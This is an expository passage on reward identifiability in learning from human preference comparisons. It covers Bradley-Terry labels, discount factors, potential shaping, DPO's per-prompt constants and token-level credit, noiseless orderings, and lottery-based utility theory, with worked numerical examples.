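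Knox and colleagues discovered the need for this while working with human labels. Their participants judged pairs of three-step segments from a delivery task, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to a destination. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50 and ends the episode, and an ordinary move gives −1 for gas. In the 1,437 labels of the first round, both segments of a pair always had the same number of moves that didn't end the episode, so the labels contained no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. A reward function fitted with Bradley-Terry and sums of rewards produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

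The second round added early-ending segments as well as pairs in which only one segment reached an end. To find out which addition mattered, the researchers removed only the pairs with early-ending segments from the full data, and the score was again −12.7. When they kept those pairs and split all 1,812 labels into ten parts, each part of about 181 labels was enough to learn a near-optimal policy. The labels without early endings were still useful to a choice model based on regret instead of summed rewards, which reached 0.999 with them. In simulations on 100 random grid worlds, where the labels did follow Bradley-Terry with summed rewards, leaving out the early-ending segments also made performance worse.

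The remedy assumes that the judge attaches no value to time after the end. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because finishing a task may free the agent to do something else useful. If the judge instead values every step after the end at v, the learning algorithm will learn R − v for all the real steps. This is because subtracting v from all rewards changes no equal-length comparison and makes the steps after the end worth 0, as the algorithm assumes.

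With v = 1, this is the same shift that made the agent push the box into the corner. From the judge's point of view, the result may be right, since finishing two steps sooner leaves time for other work worth 2. But it is wrong if the designer wanted the reward for this task alone. Skalse and colleagues define the reward in terminal states to be 0, so they make the same assumption.

### The discount factor

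One-step comparisons also can't reveal the discount factor γ. The first reward in a segment isn't discounted, so the return of a one-step segment equals its reward for any γ.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives 0 and leads to a reward of 1.5 on the next step, after which the task ends. Waiting for the larger reward is better if 1.5γ is greater than 1, which means γ is above 0.67. One-step comparisons can reveal the exact gaps between the rewards 0, 1 and 1.5 without revealing which action is better. Comparing two-step segments would help, because the segment with the delayed reward returns 1.5γ and the other returns 1, counting the step after the end as 0. With β = 1, a judge chooses the segment with the delayed reward with probability 0.587 if γ is 0.9 and 0.438 if γ is 0.5.

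Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models uses one-step segments, so those labels do not determine γ. As long as the task ends after a single response, γ has no effect because there are no later rewards to discount. It would matter if someone used the same reward for each turn of a long conversation.

Even when segments are longer, comparisons reveal only how the judge weighs earlier and later rewards within a segment. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their choice model, which treats the judge as indifferent to when something happens in the segment. They considered it just as reasonable to include a discount factor or infer one from the choices. Knox and colleagues point out that people typically don't discount by a constant factor per step, so a single γ may be the wrong description. The discount factor is also a problem for researchers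 who learn from observed behaviour, who often assume that they know it, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Identifying it requires restrictions on the rewards or, in another approach, experts who plan over different horizons.

### Rewards that a fixed length can hide

Longer segments can reveal the discount factor, but they can also hide rewards that one-step segments would show. For example, an environment might have two states, A and B, and a single action that moves the agent to the other state. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, and moving from B to A gives 0. A judge with β = 1 who compares these two steps chooses the step from A to B with probability 0.731.

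Now suppose the judge sees only two-step segments. There are two of them, A to B to A and B to A to B. Without discounting, their returns are 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, so the judge chooses each half the time. The same would happen if the rewards were 100 and −7, because both segments contain the same two steps. Even unlimited labels would therefore reveal nothing about either reward. Not knowing the rewards does no harm while the agent is confined to this loop, because it has no decisions to make, but it would in a new environment where the agent could choose between the two steps.

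Discounting restores the difference because it makes the order of the steps count. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 and 0.9, and the judge chooses the first segment with probability 0.525. Distinguishing this from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels, compared with about 19 for the single steps. Segments of three steps reveal the difference without discounting, since their returns are 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

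If γ is unknown, the two-step labels determine only the product of 1 − γ and the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 1 with γ = 0.9 gives 0.1, and so does a gap of 0.2 with γ = 0.5. Adding one-step comparisons would determine the gap and therefore γ.

A short calculation shows what comparisons of n-step segments leave open in general. Let D be a change to the reward function that affects no comparison, so that it raises the return of every n-step segment by the same amount K. Follow a trajectory for n + 1 steps, and write D₁, D₂ and so on for the changes to the rewards along the way. Steps 1 to n form one segment and steps 2 to n + 1 form another. Let M = D₂ + γD₃ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ be the contribution of the steps they share. Then

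D₁ + γM = K and M + γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ₊₁ = K,

and eliminating M gives

D₁ = (1 − γ)K + γⁿDₙ₊₁.

Without discounting, this reduces to D₁ = Dₙ₊₁. The change must repeat every n steps but can vary in between, as it does in the loop when n is 2. With γ below 1, we can apply the formula again to Dₙ₊₁, then to D₂ₙ₊₁ and so on. The last term shrinks towards zero, which leaves D₁ = (1 − γ)K/(1 − γⁿ), the same number for every possible transition. If the discount factor is known and below 1, comparisons of all segments of any one length therefore determine the rewards of possible transitions up to a constant shift, as comparisons of single steps do.

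## What noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal

Comparisons of segments can reveal the reward of a single step because a judge can look at that step alone. A whole trajectory includes everything that follows each step, so reward can move from one step to another without changing any return. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a Bradley-Terry judge with a known β compares every pair of possible trajectories from the starting states, the choice probabilities determine the reward function up to arbitrary changes to rewards on unreachable transitions and k-initial potential shaping, in which every starting state has the same potential k.

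In the example with the safe and the risky action, every trajectory has one step before the end, so the reward functions that fit the labels give −k for the safe step, 1.1 − k for the win and −1.0 − k for the loss. The risky action's expected reward is 0.05 higher than the safe action's for any k. Successor redistribution doesn't fit the labels. If it made the win and the loss worth 0.06 and 0.04, a judge with β = 1 would choose the win over the loss with probability 0.505 instead of 0.891.

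### Recovering the potential

The proof compares every other trajectory with one reference trajectory. Inverting the link function on each choice probability gives the difference between that trajectory's return and the reference's return, which remains unknown. Two reward functions R and R′ therefore produce the same choice probabilities exactly when their returns G and G′ differ by a constant k, so that G′ = G − k for every trajectory. The result holds for any strictly increasing link function, including Thurstone's. If the noise scale is also unknown, the returns are determined only up to a constant shift and positive scaling.

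Applying k-initial shaping lowers every return by k. It remains to show the converse, that any change to the reward function that lowers every return by k is k-initial shaping.

For the other direction, suppose that G′ = G − k for every trajectory. Take any state s that the agent can reach, a segment ζ of n steps that leads there from a starting state, and a continuation ξ from s onwards. The whole trajectory returns G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under R and G′(ζ) + γⁿG′(ξ) under R′. These differ by k, so

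G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side doesn't contain ξ, so the difference is the same for every continuation from s. The left-hand side doesn't contain ζ, so the route to s doesn't affect the difference either. The difference depends only on s, so we can write it as Φ(s). At a starting state ζ can be empty, which gives Φ = k. At a terminal state all later rewards are 0, so Φ = 0.

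Now take a reachable transition from s to s′, with reward R under the first function and R′ under the second, and let ξ′ be a continuation from s′. Then

Φ(s) = [R + γG(ξ′)] − [R′ + γG′(ξ′)] = R − R′ + γΦ(s′),

and rearranging gives R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

Whole trajectories can also reveal the constant shift that segments of equal length hide. In the grid world with γ = 0.9, a judge with β = 1 compares going straight to a goal three steps away with never arriving. The judge prefers going straight 99.9% of the time if the reward is −1 per step, and 0.1% of the time if it is +1. The shift stays hidden only if all trajectories have the same number of steps. In that case, it changes every return equally, so by the theorem it is a case of shaping and can't alter the best policy.

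In tasks that never end, a judge sees only the beginning of each trajectory. After 50 steps with γ = 0.9, shaping has changed the return by 0.005Φ(s₅₀) − Φ(s₀). A difference of 10 between the potentials of two final states therefore changes the return difference by only 0.05. Detecting that change in an otherwise even choice takes about 6,000 judgments of the same pair, so in practice the theorem still describes what the labels leave undetermined.

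### Pairs with the same start

Suppose both trajectories in a pair always begin in the same state. Each starting state then needs its own reference trajectory and has its own unknown constant, k(s₀). The construction of the potential still works with k(s₀) in place of k. A state that the agent can reach from two different starts still gets only one potential, because G(ξ) − G′(ξ) is the same whichever start the agent came from. But the starting states no longer need equal potentials. Any potential shaping fits the data, because it lowers both returns in a pair by Φ(s₀), which cancels. Comparisons from the same start therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping and free changes on unreachable transitions. In an environment with only one starting state, this is the same result as before.

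In the earlier example with two starting states, shaping changed the returns of two trajectories from 4 and 6 to 2 and 1. A judge with β = 1 who compares the two trajectories picks the second with probability 0.881 before the change and 0.269 after. Comparisons between trajectories with the same starting state would not reveal the change.

This missing information isn't needed for choosing a policy in the same environment. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best one. This is useful because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. Shaping also preserves each action's advantage, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy straight away. The advantage doesn't change because both expected returns fall by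 the potential of the current state.

### Tokens as steps

Language model training is the most common case of comparisons from the same start. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process. The starting state is the prompt, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is the text so far. A special token ends the answer, and the judge compares two complete answers to the same prompt. There is no discounting (γ = 1), but the proof above still works because every answer ends.

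Suppose one answer consists of the tokens A, B and C, and another of A and D. The table gives two reward functions for them. One gives a reward only at the end of the answer, while the other spreads the reward over the tokens.

| Token | Reward at the end | Reward spread out | Potential after the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, after A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, after A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
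| D, after A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first answer has a return of 2 under both reward functions, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, and the second has a return of 1. A judge with β = 1 therefore chooses the first with probability 0.731 in both cases. Both answers start with A, so a reward of 0.5 for A raises both returns, and the reward for D must be 0.5 lower to keep the second return at 1.

Two per-token reward functions r and r′ that give every complete answer the same total always differ by potential shaping. To prove this, let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens written so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given text, so this sum is well defined. Adding a token a to the text s changes Φ by r′(s,a) − r(s,a), which means that

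r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

At the end of an answer, Φ is the difference between the two totals, which is 0, as shaping requires. If the totals instead differ by the same constant c for every answer to a prompt, starting the sum at −c makes it end at 0. The current text and the chosen token determine the next text, so any such shaping can be written as a reward for single tokens. Skalse and colleagues point out that in random environments, a reward that depends only on state and action allows fewer kinds of shaping.

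We can therefore move all of an answer's reward to its last token, or spread it out again, without affecting any choice. *RED* (2024) uses this freedom to split the score of a reward model trained on whole answers over the tokens, so that the language model gets feedback earlier. It justifies the split as potential shaping and takes the token rewards from the reward model's output layer, whereas a related method, ABC, uses the model's attention weights. Both splits may help training, but we can't tell from whole-answer labels which is closer to what the judge valued.

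### A constant for each prompt

A reward model that scores complete answers has one unknown constant per prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, works because this constant cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training goal, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x, and let λ be the strength of the penalty (β in their notation). The best policy is

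π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. But λ ln Z(x) is the same for every answer to x, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula when both answers have the same prompt. DPO can therefore leave it out and fit the log ratio, λ ln(π/π_ref), directly to the labels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the best policy either. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form λ ln(π/π_ref), namely the one for which Z(x) = 1.

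Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 2 and 1, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that λ = 1. Then Z = (e² + e)/2 = 5.05, and its logarithm is 1.62. DPO's scores for the answers are 0.38 and −0.62, and the trained model gives the better answer with probability 0.731. A second prompt whose answers have rewards 0.5 and −0.5 would get the same scores and the same policy. Both policies are right, but we can't tell from the scores that the answers to the first prompt are worth 1.5 more than those to the second.

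The scores can even rank prompts the wrong way round. The two scores average −0.12 over the reference model's answers. If the rewards were 5 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the average reward would rise from 1.5 to 3, but the average score would fall to −1.33. The average score always equals −λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained one, which measures how much they differ, so it is never positive. A low average score on a prompt therefore shows that training changed the model a lot on that prompt, but is little evidence of whether its answers are good. In their later paper, Rafailov and colleagues use this equality to explain why DPO's scores tend to fall during training, even for preferred answers if the reference model was first fine-tuned on them.

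With a separate reward model, the constants can also make training unstable. Suppose the language model currently gives each of two answers half the time. A basic policy gradient method samples an answer and changes the model in proportion to that answer's reward. If the better answer has a reward of 2 and the worse has a reward of 1, the update towards the better answer is 1 or −0.5, depending on which is sampled, and averages 0.25. With rewards of 102 and 101, the update is 51 or −50.5. The average is still 0.25, but it is small compared with the random variation. Rafailov and colleagues identify this as a possible source of instability and describe earlier work that normalised the rewards to average zero for each prompt.

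The constants can still change the best policy when the model influences later prompts, as in a conversation. Comparing whole conversations from the same opening avoids this, because the only unknown constant then depends on the opening, which the model doesn't choose.

### Reading token rewards as credit

DPO trains on whole answers, but its score is a sum of log ratios for the individual tokens, and it is tempting to read each one as the credit that a token deserves. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues derive what these numbers are when training succeeds. For a token a added to the text s, the log ratio equals

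r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the highest return, after the penalty, that the model can expect from that text onwards. DPO thus shapes the reward with V as the potential. It arrives at the same token scores whether the original reward was spread out or paid at the end.

The scores depend on the reference model. Suppose one reference model always begins with A, continues with B or D equally often, and always writes C after B. A second model writes C after B only one time in ten and otherwise ends the answer with a token E, which gives a total reward of 0. With λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

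| Token | Score if C always follows B | Score if C rarely follows B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| C | 0 | 1.51 |
| D | −0.62 | 0.22 |

In both cases the answer with C scores 1 more than the answer with D, apart from rounding, so the predicted choices are the same. But with the first reference model B gets all the credit, because C is certain to follow it, while with the second B is risky and C gets the credit. The numbers measure how much a token improves the answer's prospects, given what the model would otherwise write. This is a reasonable meaning of credit, though it differs from the value the judge places on the token, and comparisons of whole answers determine it once λ and the reference model are fixed.

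Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which the scores look sensible. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's token scores flagged the two errors, while the other tokens kept similar scores. This is encouraging, but they inspected only a few examples and call for a larger study. *T-REG* (2024) expresses more doubt, noting that DPO's token rewards often lack direct guidance because they only redistribute a reward for the whole sequence.

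*Se-DPO* (2026) compared token scores during training with those of the finished model. The rankings became more similar over time, but the overlap between the highest-scoring fifths of tokens stayed limited. Anyone who uses the scores to find the important tokens may therefore get different answers at different points in training. This doesn't prove that the labels leave the final scores undetermined, since an unfinished model's scores can change for other reasons.

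Changing the training objective doesn't add information about individual tokens if the labels stay the same. *TokenRatio* (2026) argues that existing token-level methods still fit a Bradley-Terry model of whole sequences and differ mainly in how they spread its signal over the steps. It proposes a Bradley-Terry model of token choices, but still learns from comparisons of whole answers. Any conclusion about tokens that those comparisons don't determine must come from the model's assumptions.

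### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparisons across prompts can recover the differences between the prompts' constants. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1 for one prompt and 0.5 and −0.5 for the other, DPO gives the better answers to both prompts the same score, so it predicts an even choice between them. A judge with β = 1 would choose the first with probability 0.818, which reveals the gap of 1.5 between their rewards. With unlimited labels, one such pair linking each additional prompt to the earlier ones is enough to leave only one constant undetermined for the whole reward function, as in the theorem for whole trajectories.

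Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. They prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward up to one additive constant, under assumptions about the network and the smoothness of the reward. But they bound the average error over pairs like those in the data, so if both answers in every pair share a prompt, the bound allows a different constant for each prompt. The labels then don't link the prompts, though the network may if it represents answers to different prompts in similar ways.

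Comparisons across prompts may also produce more accurate labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove this in a longer version, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, for rewards with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution within each prompt. Two answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so the judge makes fewer mistakes. If rewards within each prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1/β, judges label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards are also normal with that standard deviation, the variance doubles for pairs across prompts, and the share rises to about 72.5%.

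In experiments with six language models and two datasets, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than the same number of same-prompt labels. The advantage was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality. When Sun and colleagues ranked ten answers per prompt and compared only the two in the middle, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they compared the best with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt labels shrank. They tested each reward model by using it to choose among answers to a single prompt, where the constants make no difference, so the improvement must come from more informative labels rather than from recovering the constants.

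The improvement may not carry over to human judges. The labels in these experiments came from another reward model, which scores every answer on one scale, with simulated errors added. A person may easily say which of two poems is better but have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a good recipe. If the judgments across prompts don't follow from a common reward, the constants that a learning algorithm infers from them will reflect its choice model more than the judge's values.

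## What noiseless comparisons reveal

Unlimited labels from a noiseless judge reveal the complete order of the segments by return, including ties, but not how far apart the returns are. In the one-shot gamble between a win and a loss, the order isn't enough to tell whether gambling is better than playing safe. In some other environments, the order determines the reward function almost completely. How much it determines depends on which sums of rewards the judge can compare.

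### The order of segments

Skalse and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about the reward function remains in every environment, even if the judge compares all trajectory segments that contain no impossible transitions, including empty segments. Multiplying the reward function by a positive constant never changes the order of the segments, and neither does changing the rewards of impossible transitions.

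The second limit is an upper bound on the changes that leave the order intact. Apart from its effect on impossible transitions, any such change must be zero-preserving and monotonic, which means it keeps the order of the single rewards and keeps zeros at zero. The proof needs only single steps and the empty segment. If a change reverses the order of two rewards, the judge's choice between those two steps also reverses. If a reward becomes zero or stops being zero, the judge's choice between that step and the empty segment changes.

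The two limits are far apart, since a monotonic change can turn a prize of 1.1 into 0.9 or 1,000 while the loss stays at −1.0. Skalse and colleagues give two small environments to show that neither limit can be improved in general. The first has one state and two actions, a₁ with reward 1 and a₂ with reward 1 + γ. Taking a₁ twice also returns 1 + γ, so the judge is indifferent between that and taking a₂ once. Any reward function that fits this tie must satisfy

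R(a₂) = (1 + γ)R(a₁).

(The printed paper mistakenly swaps the two actions in this equation.) The judge also prefers a₁ to the empty segment, so R(a₁) is positive and the rewards are known up to a positive factor. With γ = 0.9, they are 1 and 1.9, up to that factor. Raising the second to 2.0 would keep their order but break the tie.

The second environment has two states and a single action, which moves the agent from the first state to the second for a positive reward and then keeps it there for a reward of 0. Every non-empty segment from the first state has the same positive return and all other segments return 0, so the order is the same for any positive reward. But with only one non-zero reward, every zero-preserving monotonic change is also a positive scaling. The one-shot gamble shows the difference between them. Nothing happens after the outcome, so every segment returns 1.1, 0 or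 −1.0, and the labels stay the same as long as the win is positive, the safe result zero and the loss negative.

### How sums reveal ratios

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) points out that a monotonic change to individual rewards can change the order of their sums. Suppose a small step has a reward of 1 and a big step has a reward of 3. The judge prefers one big step (3) to two small ones (2). If we lower the big step's reward to 1.5, it is still larger than the small step's, but the judge now prefers the two small steps. Each such comparison limits the ratio between the rewards. A one-step problem has no sums to compare, so it has no such limits.

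Suppose the agent can play the gamble repeatedly, without discounting. A segment with ten wins and eleven losses returns 10 × 1.1 − 11 × 1.0 = 0, so the judge is indifferent between this segment and doing nothing. The tie fixes the ratio of the prize to the loss at 1.1. If the prize were 0.9, the segment would return −2 and the judge would prefer doing nothing. Such segments are not rare, since 21 plays at even odds contain exactly ten wins about 17% of the time.

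The ratio can be determined even without an exact tie. Comparing m wins and n losses with doing nothing shows whether the ratio is above, below or equal to n/m. Because fractions can get as close as we like to any number, the answers for all m and n together determine the ratio exactly. At even odds, choosing between the two actions takes only one comparison, between a two-step segment containing one win and one loss and the empty segment. The risky action is better if the two-step segment returns more than 0.

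The judge can also compare segments of equal length, such as a win and a loss, which return 0.1, against two safe steps, which return 0. A constant added to every reward cancels, as it does with noisy labels, so equal-length comparisons can only show where the safe reward lies between the rewards for a loss and a win. In the example it is 48% of the way from the loss to the win. Longer segments locate it more precisely. Two steps are enough to distinguish a prize of 1.1 from one of 0.9, but distinguishing 1.1 from 1.2 takes eleven, for example five wins and six losses against eleven safe steps.

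This only works because there are three different rewards. If an agent can repeat just two actions, with rewards a and b, then an n-step segment that takes the first action k times returns

ka + (n − k)b = nb + k(a − b).

If a is larger than b, the judge prefers whichever segment takes the first action more often, no matter how much larger a is, so the labels reveal only which reward is larger.

With discounting, the return also depends on the order of the outcomes. For γ = 0.9 and a prize of 1.1, a win followed by a loss returns 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, while a loss followed by a win returns −1.0 + 0.99 = −0.01. The judge prefers the first segment to doing nothing, which shows that the prize is above 0.9, and prefers doing nothing to the second, which shows that the prize is below 1.11. These labels still limit the ratio, but they don't show whether the prize is above 1.0, which is the question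 the agent faces.

### When the labels don't determine the best policy

Knox and colleagues prove that even infinitely many noiseless labels can leave the best policy undetermined. In the first of their two counterexamples, the one-shot gamble, prizes of 1.1 and 0.9 produce the same labels but different best actions.

Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the largest possible loss doesn't help much either. If we fix the reward for losing at −1 and let the prize be any positive number, the average loss from gambling is at most 0.5, while the loss from playing safe has no upper limit, so the rule favors the gamble. If we instead fix the prize at 1 and let the reward for losing be any negative number, the loss from playing safe is at most 0.5, and the rule favors that option. The two versions contain the same reward functions up to scaling, so the recommendation comes from the choice of unit.

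The second counterexample has no randomness. From the starting state, an agent can take a shortcut that ends the task with a reward of −10, or it can move to a second state and end the task from there. Every step except the shortcut has the same reward. If that reward is −4, the two-step route returns −8 and is better than the shortcut. If it is −6, the route returns −12 and the shortcut is better. In both cases, a noiseless judge who compares single steps prefers any ordinary step to the shortcut and is indifferent between ordinary steps. A Bradley-Terry judge with β = 1 would prefer the ordinary step 99.8% of the time in the first case and 98.2% in the second, so noisy choices would distinguish the two cases.

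Comparing the whole two-step route with the shortcut would reveal which is better. But Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed segment length, by making the ordinary route one step longer than the segments. The table gives a version for two-step segments, in which the ordinary route has three steps.

| Two-step segment | Return if ordinary steps give −3 | Return if ordinary steps give −4 |
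|---|---|---|
| Last step of the route, then a step after the end | −3 | −4 |
| Two ordinary steps | −6 | −8 |
| Shortcut, then a step after the end | −10 | −10 |
| Step back to the start, then the shortcut | −13 | −14 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the full route has a return of −9 in one and −12 in the other, so the best policy differs. The judge never sees all three steps of the route in one segment.

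The gamble is the more serious of the two problems. In a deterministic environment, the best policy from a given start follows the trajectory with the highest return, so a judge who ranks whole trajectories identifies it without giving any cardinal information. In the gamble, no single trajectory represents the risky action, because the action's value depends on both outcomes and their odds.

Training directly on noiseless labels, without a reward function, doesn't avoid the problem. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* compares the trajectories in a group at each step and gives each one the score

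(2ρ − (n − 1))/(n − 1),

where n is the number of trajectories still running and ρ is the number of them with a lower sum of remaining rewards, counting ties as one half. Any strictly increasing change to these sums leaves the scores the same. In the gamble, a win beats every safe result and a loss is beaten by every safe result. At even odds, the two actions therefore get the same average score whatever the prize. If the chance of winning were 60%, the scores would favor the gamble even if a loss cost 1,000.

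### The order of whole trajectories

If the judge compares whole trajectories from the starting states, positive scaling, k-initial potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward on unreachable transitions all leave the order unchanged. Skalse and colleagues derive most of this from their result on noisy comparisons. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the better trajectory more than half the time, so any change to the reward that preserves all the noisy probabilities also preserves the order.

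The proof covers only this direction, and the true ambiguity can be larger. In the gamble, the judge sees three trajectories and no empty segment, so the comparisons no longer fix the zero point of the returns. Returns of 5, 4 and −100 fit the order as well as 1.1, 0 and −1.0 do, and no combination of scaling and shaping turns one set into the other.

Two reward functions put the trajectories in the same order exactly when the returns under one are a strictly increasing function of the returns under the other. If the graph of this function is a straight line, the two reward functions differ only by scaling, k-initial shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. If the graph is curved, there is ambiguity beyond these three changes. Skalse and colleagues note that this additional ambiguity exists in some environments, but leave open whether it exists in all.

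They also argue that the order of the segments determines the order of the trajectories, because one can compare the first n steps of two trajectories for larger and larger n. This argument holds for strict preferences but can fail for ties. Suppose γ = 0.8. Action A ends the task with a reward of 1, while action B gives 0 and then 0.25 per step forever. Both trajectories return 1, but every finite segment that starts with B returns less than 1. Segments that start after B return 0.988 if they have seven steps and 1.040 if they have eight, so none returns between 1 and 1.01. Raising the reward for A to 1.01 therefore changes no comparison between segments, but it breaks the tie between the two trajectories.

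In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later found a result for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If γ is at least 0.5 and two such reward functions put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, including sequences the environment doesn't allow, then their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

The proof mixes two kinds of steps over time. Let L be the lowest reward, H the highest and M any other. If γ is at least 0.5, sequences of L-steps and H-steps can produce any return between those of L forever and H forever, because any number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is then a sum of distinct powers of γ. One of these sequences therefore ties with M forever, and the tie fixes M relative to L and H. For example, let γ = 0.5, L = 0 and H = 1. Two H-steps followed by L forever return 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and M forever returns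 2M. If the judge is indifferent between them, M must be 0.75. This adapts the argument with ten wins and eleven losses to discounting.

In an environment with a single state, the agent can take the actions in any order, so every sequence can occur. The trajectory order then determines the reward function up to a positive factor and an additive constant. Some environments therefore have no additional ambiguity, which answers the question that Skalse and colleagues left open.

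Skalse and Abate weren't sure whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.2 and a single state has three actions with rewards 0, x and 1. Discounted to a given step, all later rewards can change the comparison by at most 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 0.25. If x is between 0.25 and 0.75, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better, so the order is the same for x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. Similar examples exist for every γ below 1/3, so only the range from 1/3 to 0.5 remains unclear. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

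It matters much more whether the judge can compare all sequences. Skalse and Abate point out that their result can fail if we consider only possible trajectories. The exception is a tree-shaped environment, such as the one-shot gamble, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and gets no reward after reaching the end of a branch. They consider this case less relevant because tailoring a reward function to one tree requires detailed knowledge of it, and the function would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. That is a good reason if the aim is to write a reward function, but the restriction seems hard to avoid when learning one from comparisons, since nobody can record an impossible trajectory. They leave other restricted sets of trajectories to future work.

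### Choices between lotteries

A judge can reveal cardinal information without making any mistakes if the options themselves involve chance. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, offered as one option. Suppose the judge chooses between the safe result for certain and a lottery that gives the win with probability p and the loss otherwise. The lottery's expected return is

1.1p − 1.0(1 − p) = 2.1p − 1,

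so a judge who goes by expected return picks it if p is above 0.476. With a prize of 0.9, p would have to be above 0.526. At even odds the judge therefore takes the lottery in the first case and refuses it in the second, and a single noiseless label distinguishes the two prizes.

The general result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They assumed that a person can rank any two lotteries, that the rankings contain no cycles, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Their last axiom is independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains it with a biased coin: if two compound lotteries use the same coin and give the same thing for heads, the person's preference between them depends only on what each gives for tails. By the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the person ranks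 lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant.

To find the utilities, we can set the worst trajectory to 0 and the best to 1, which fixes the factor and the constant. The utility of any other trajectory is the probability p at which the judge is indifferent between getting that trajectory for certain and a lottery that gives the best one with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The safe result gets a utility of 0.476, the same position between the loss and the win that we found from repeated play.

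Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem with the return as the utility function. Noiseless choices between lotteries therefore determine the reward function up to positive scaling, k-initial potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward of unreachable transitions. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal as much if the noise scale is unknown.

The axioms alone don't guarantee that the utility is a sum of rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies them to environments with finitely many trajectories and gets a function that assigns a number to each whole trajectory. Skalse and Abate point out that many such functions don't correspond to any reward function. The result on lotteries therefore assumes that the judge's utility is a return.

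It also assumes that the judge considers lotteries with any odds, including odds that never occur in the environment. Policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over trajectories. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the order of all policies determines the reward up to potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. In the gamble example, a policy can only mix the safe action with the even-odds gamble. A judge who ranks these mixtures reveals that the gamble is better, but not how its value splits between the win and the loss. If the odds might change later, the judge has to consider other odds as well.

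*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses another restriction and compares only lotteries with the same distribution over starting states. Like comparisons of trajectories from the same start, these comparisons can't reveal any potential shaping.

### Can people judge such options?

Knox and colleagues point out that learning from comparisons of lotteries is a different problem, because each label compares two distributions over trajectories. A lottery with two outcomes is easy to describe in words, but a robot's policy may have thousands of possible outcomes. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider even one infinite trajectory too much data for a person to process, let alone a distribution over such trajectories.

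They propose repetition as a substitute. In an infinite trajectory, the share of time spent in each state can serve as a probability, and a long enough segment approximates that share as closely as we like. They prove that noiseless choices between finite segments determine a reward function that ranks lotteries correctly, assuming that the judge evaluates each segment by its return plus an estimate of the return that will follow. The judge may make mistakes, as long as they choose the better segment more than half the time. But like Skalse and Abate, they allow any sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. For the one-shot gamble, the judge would have to evaluate ten wins and eleven losses in a row, although the agent can play only once.

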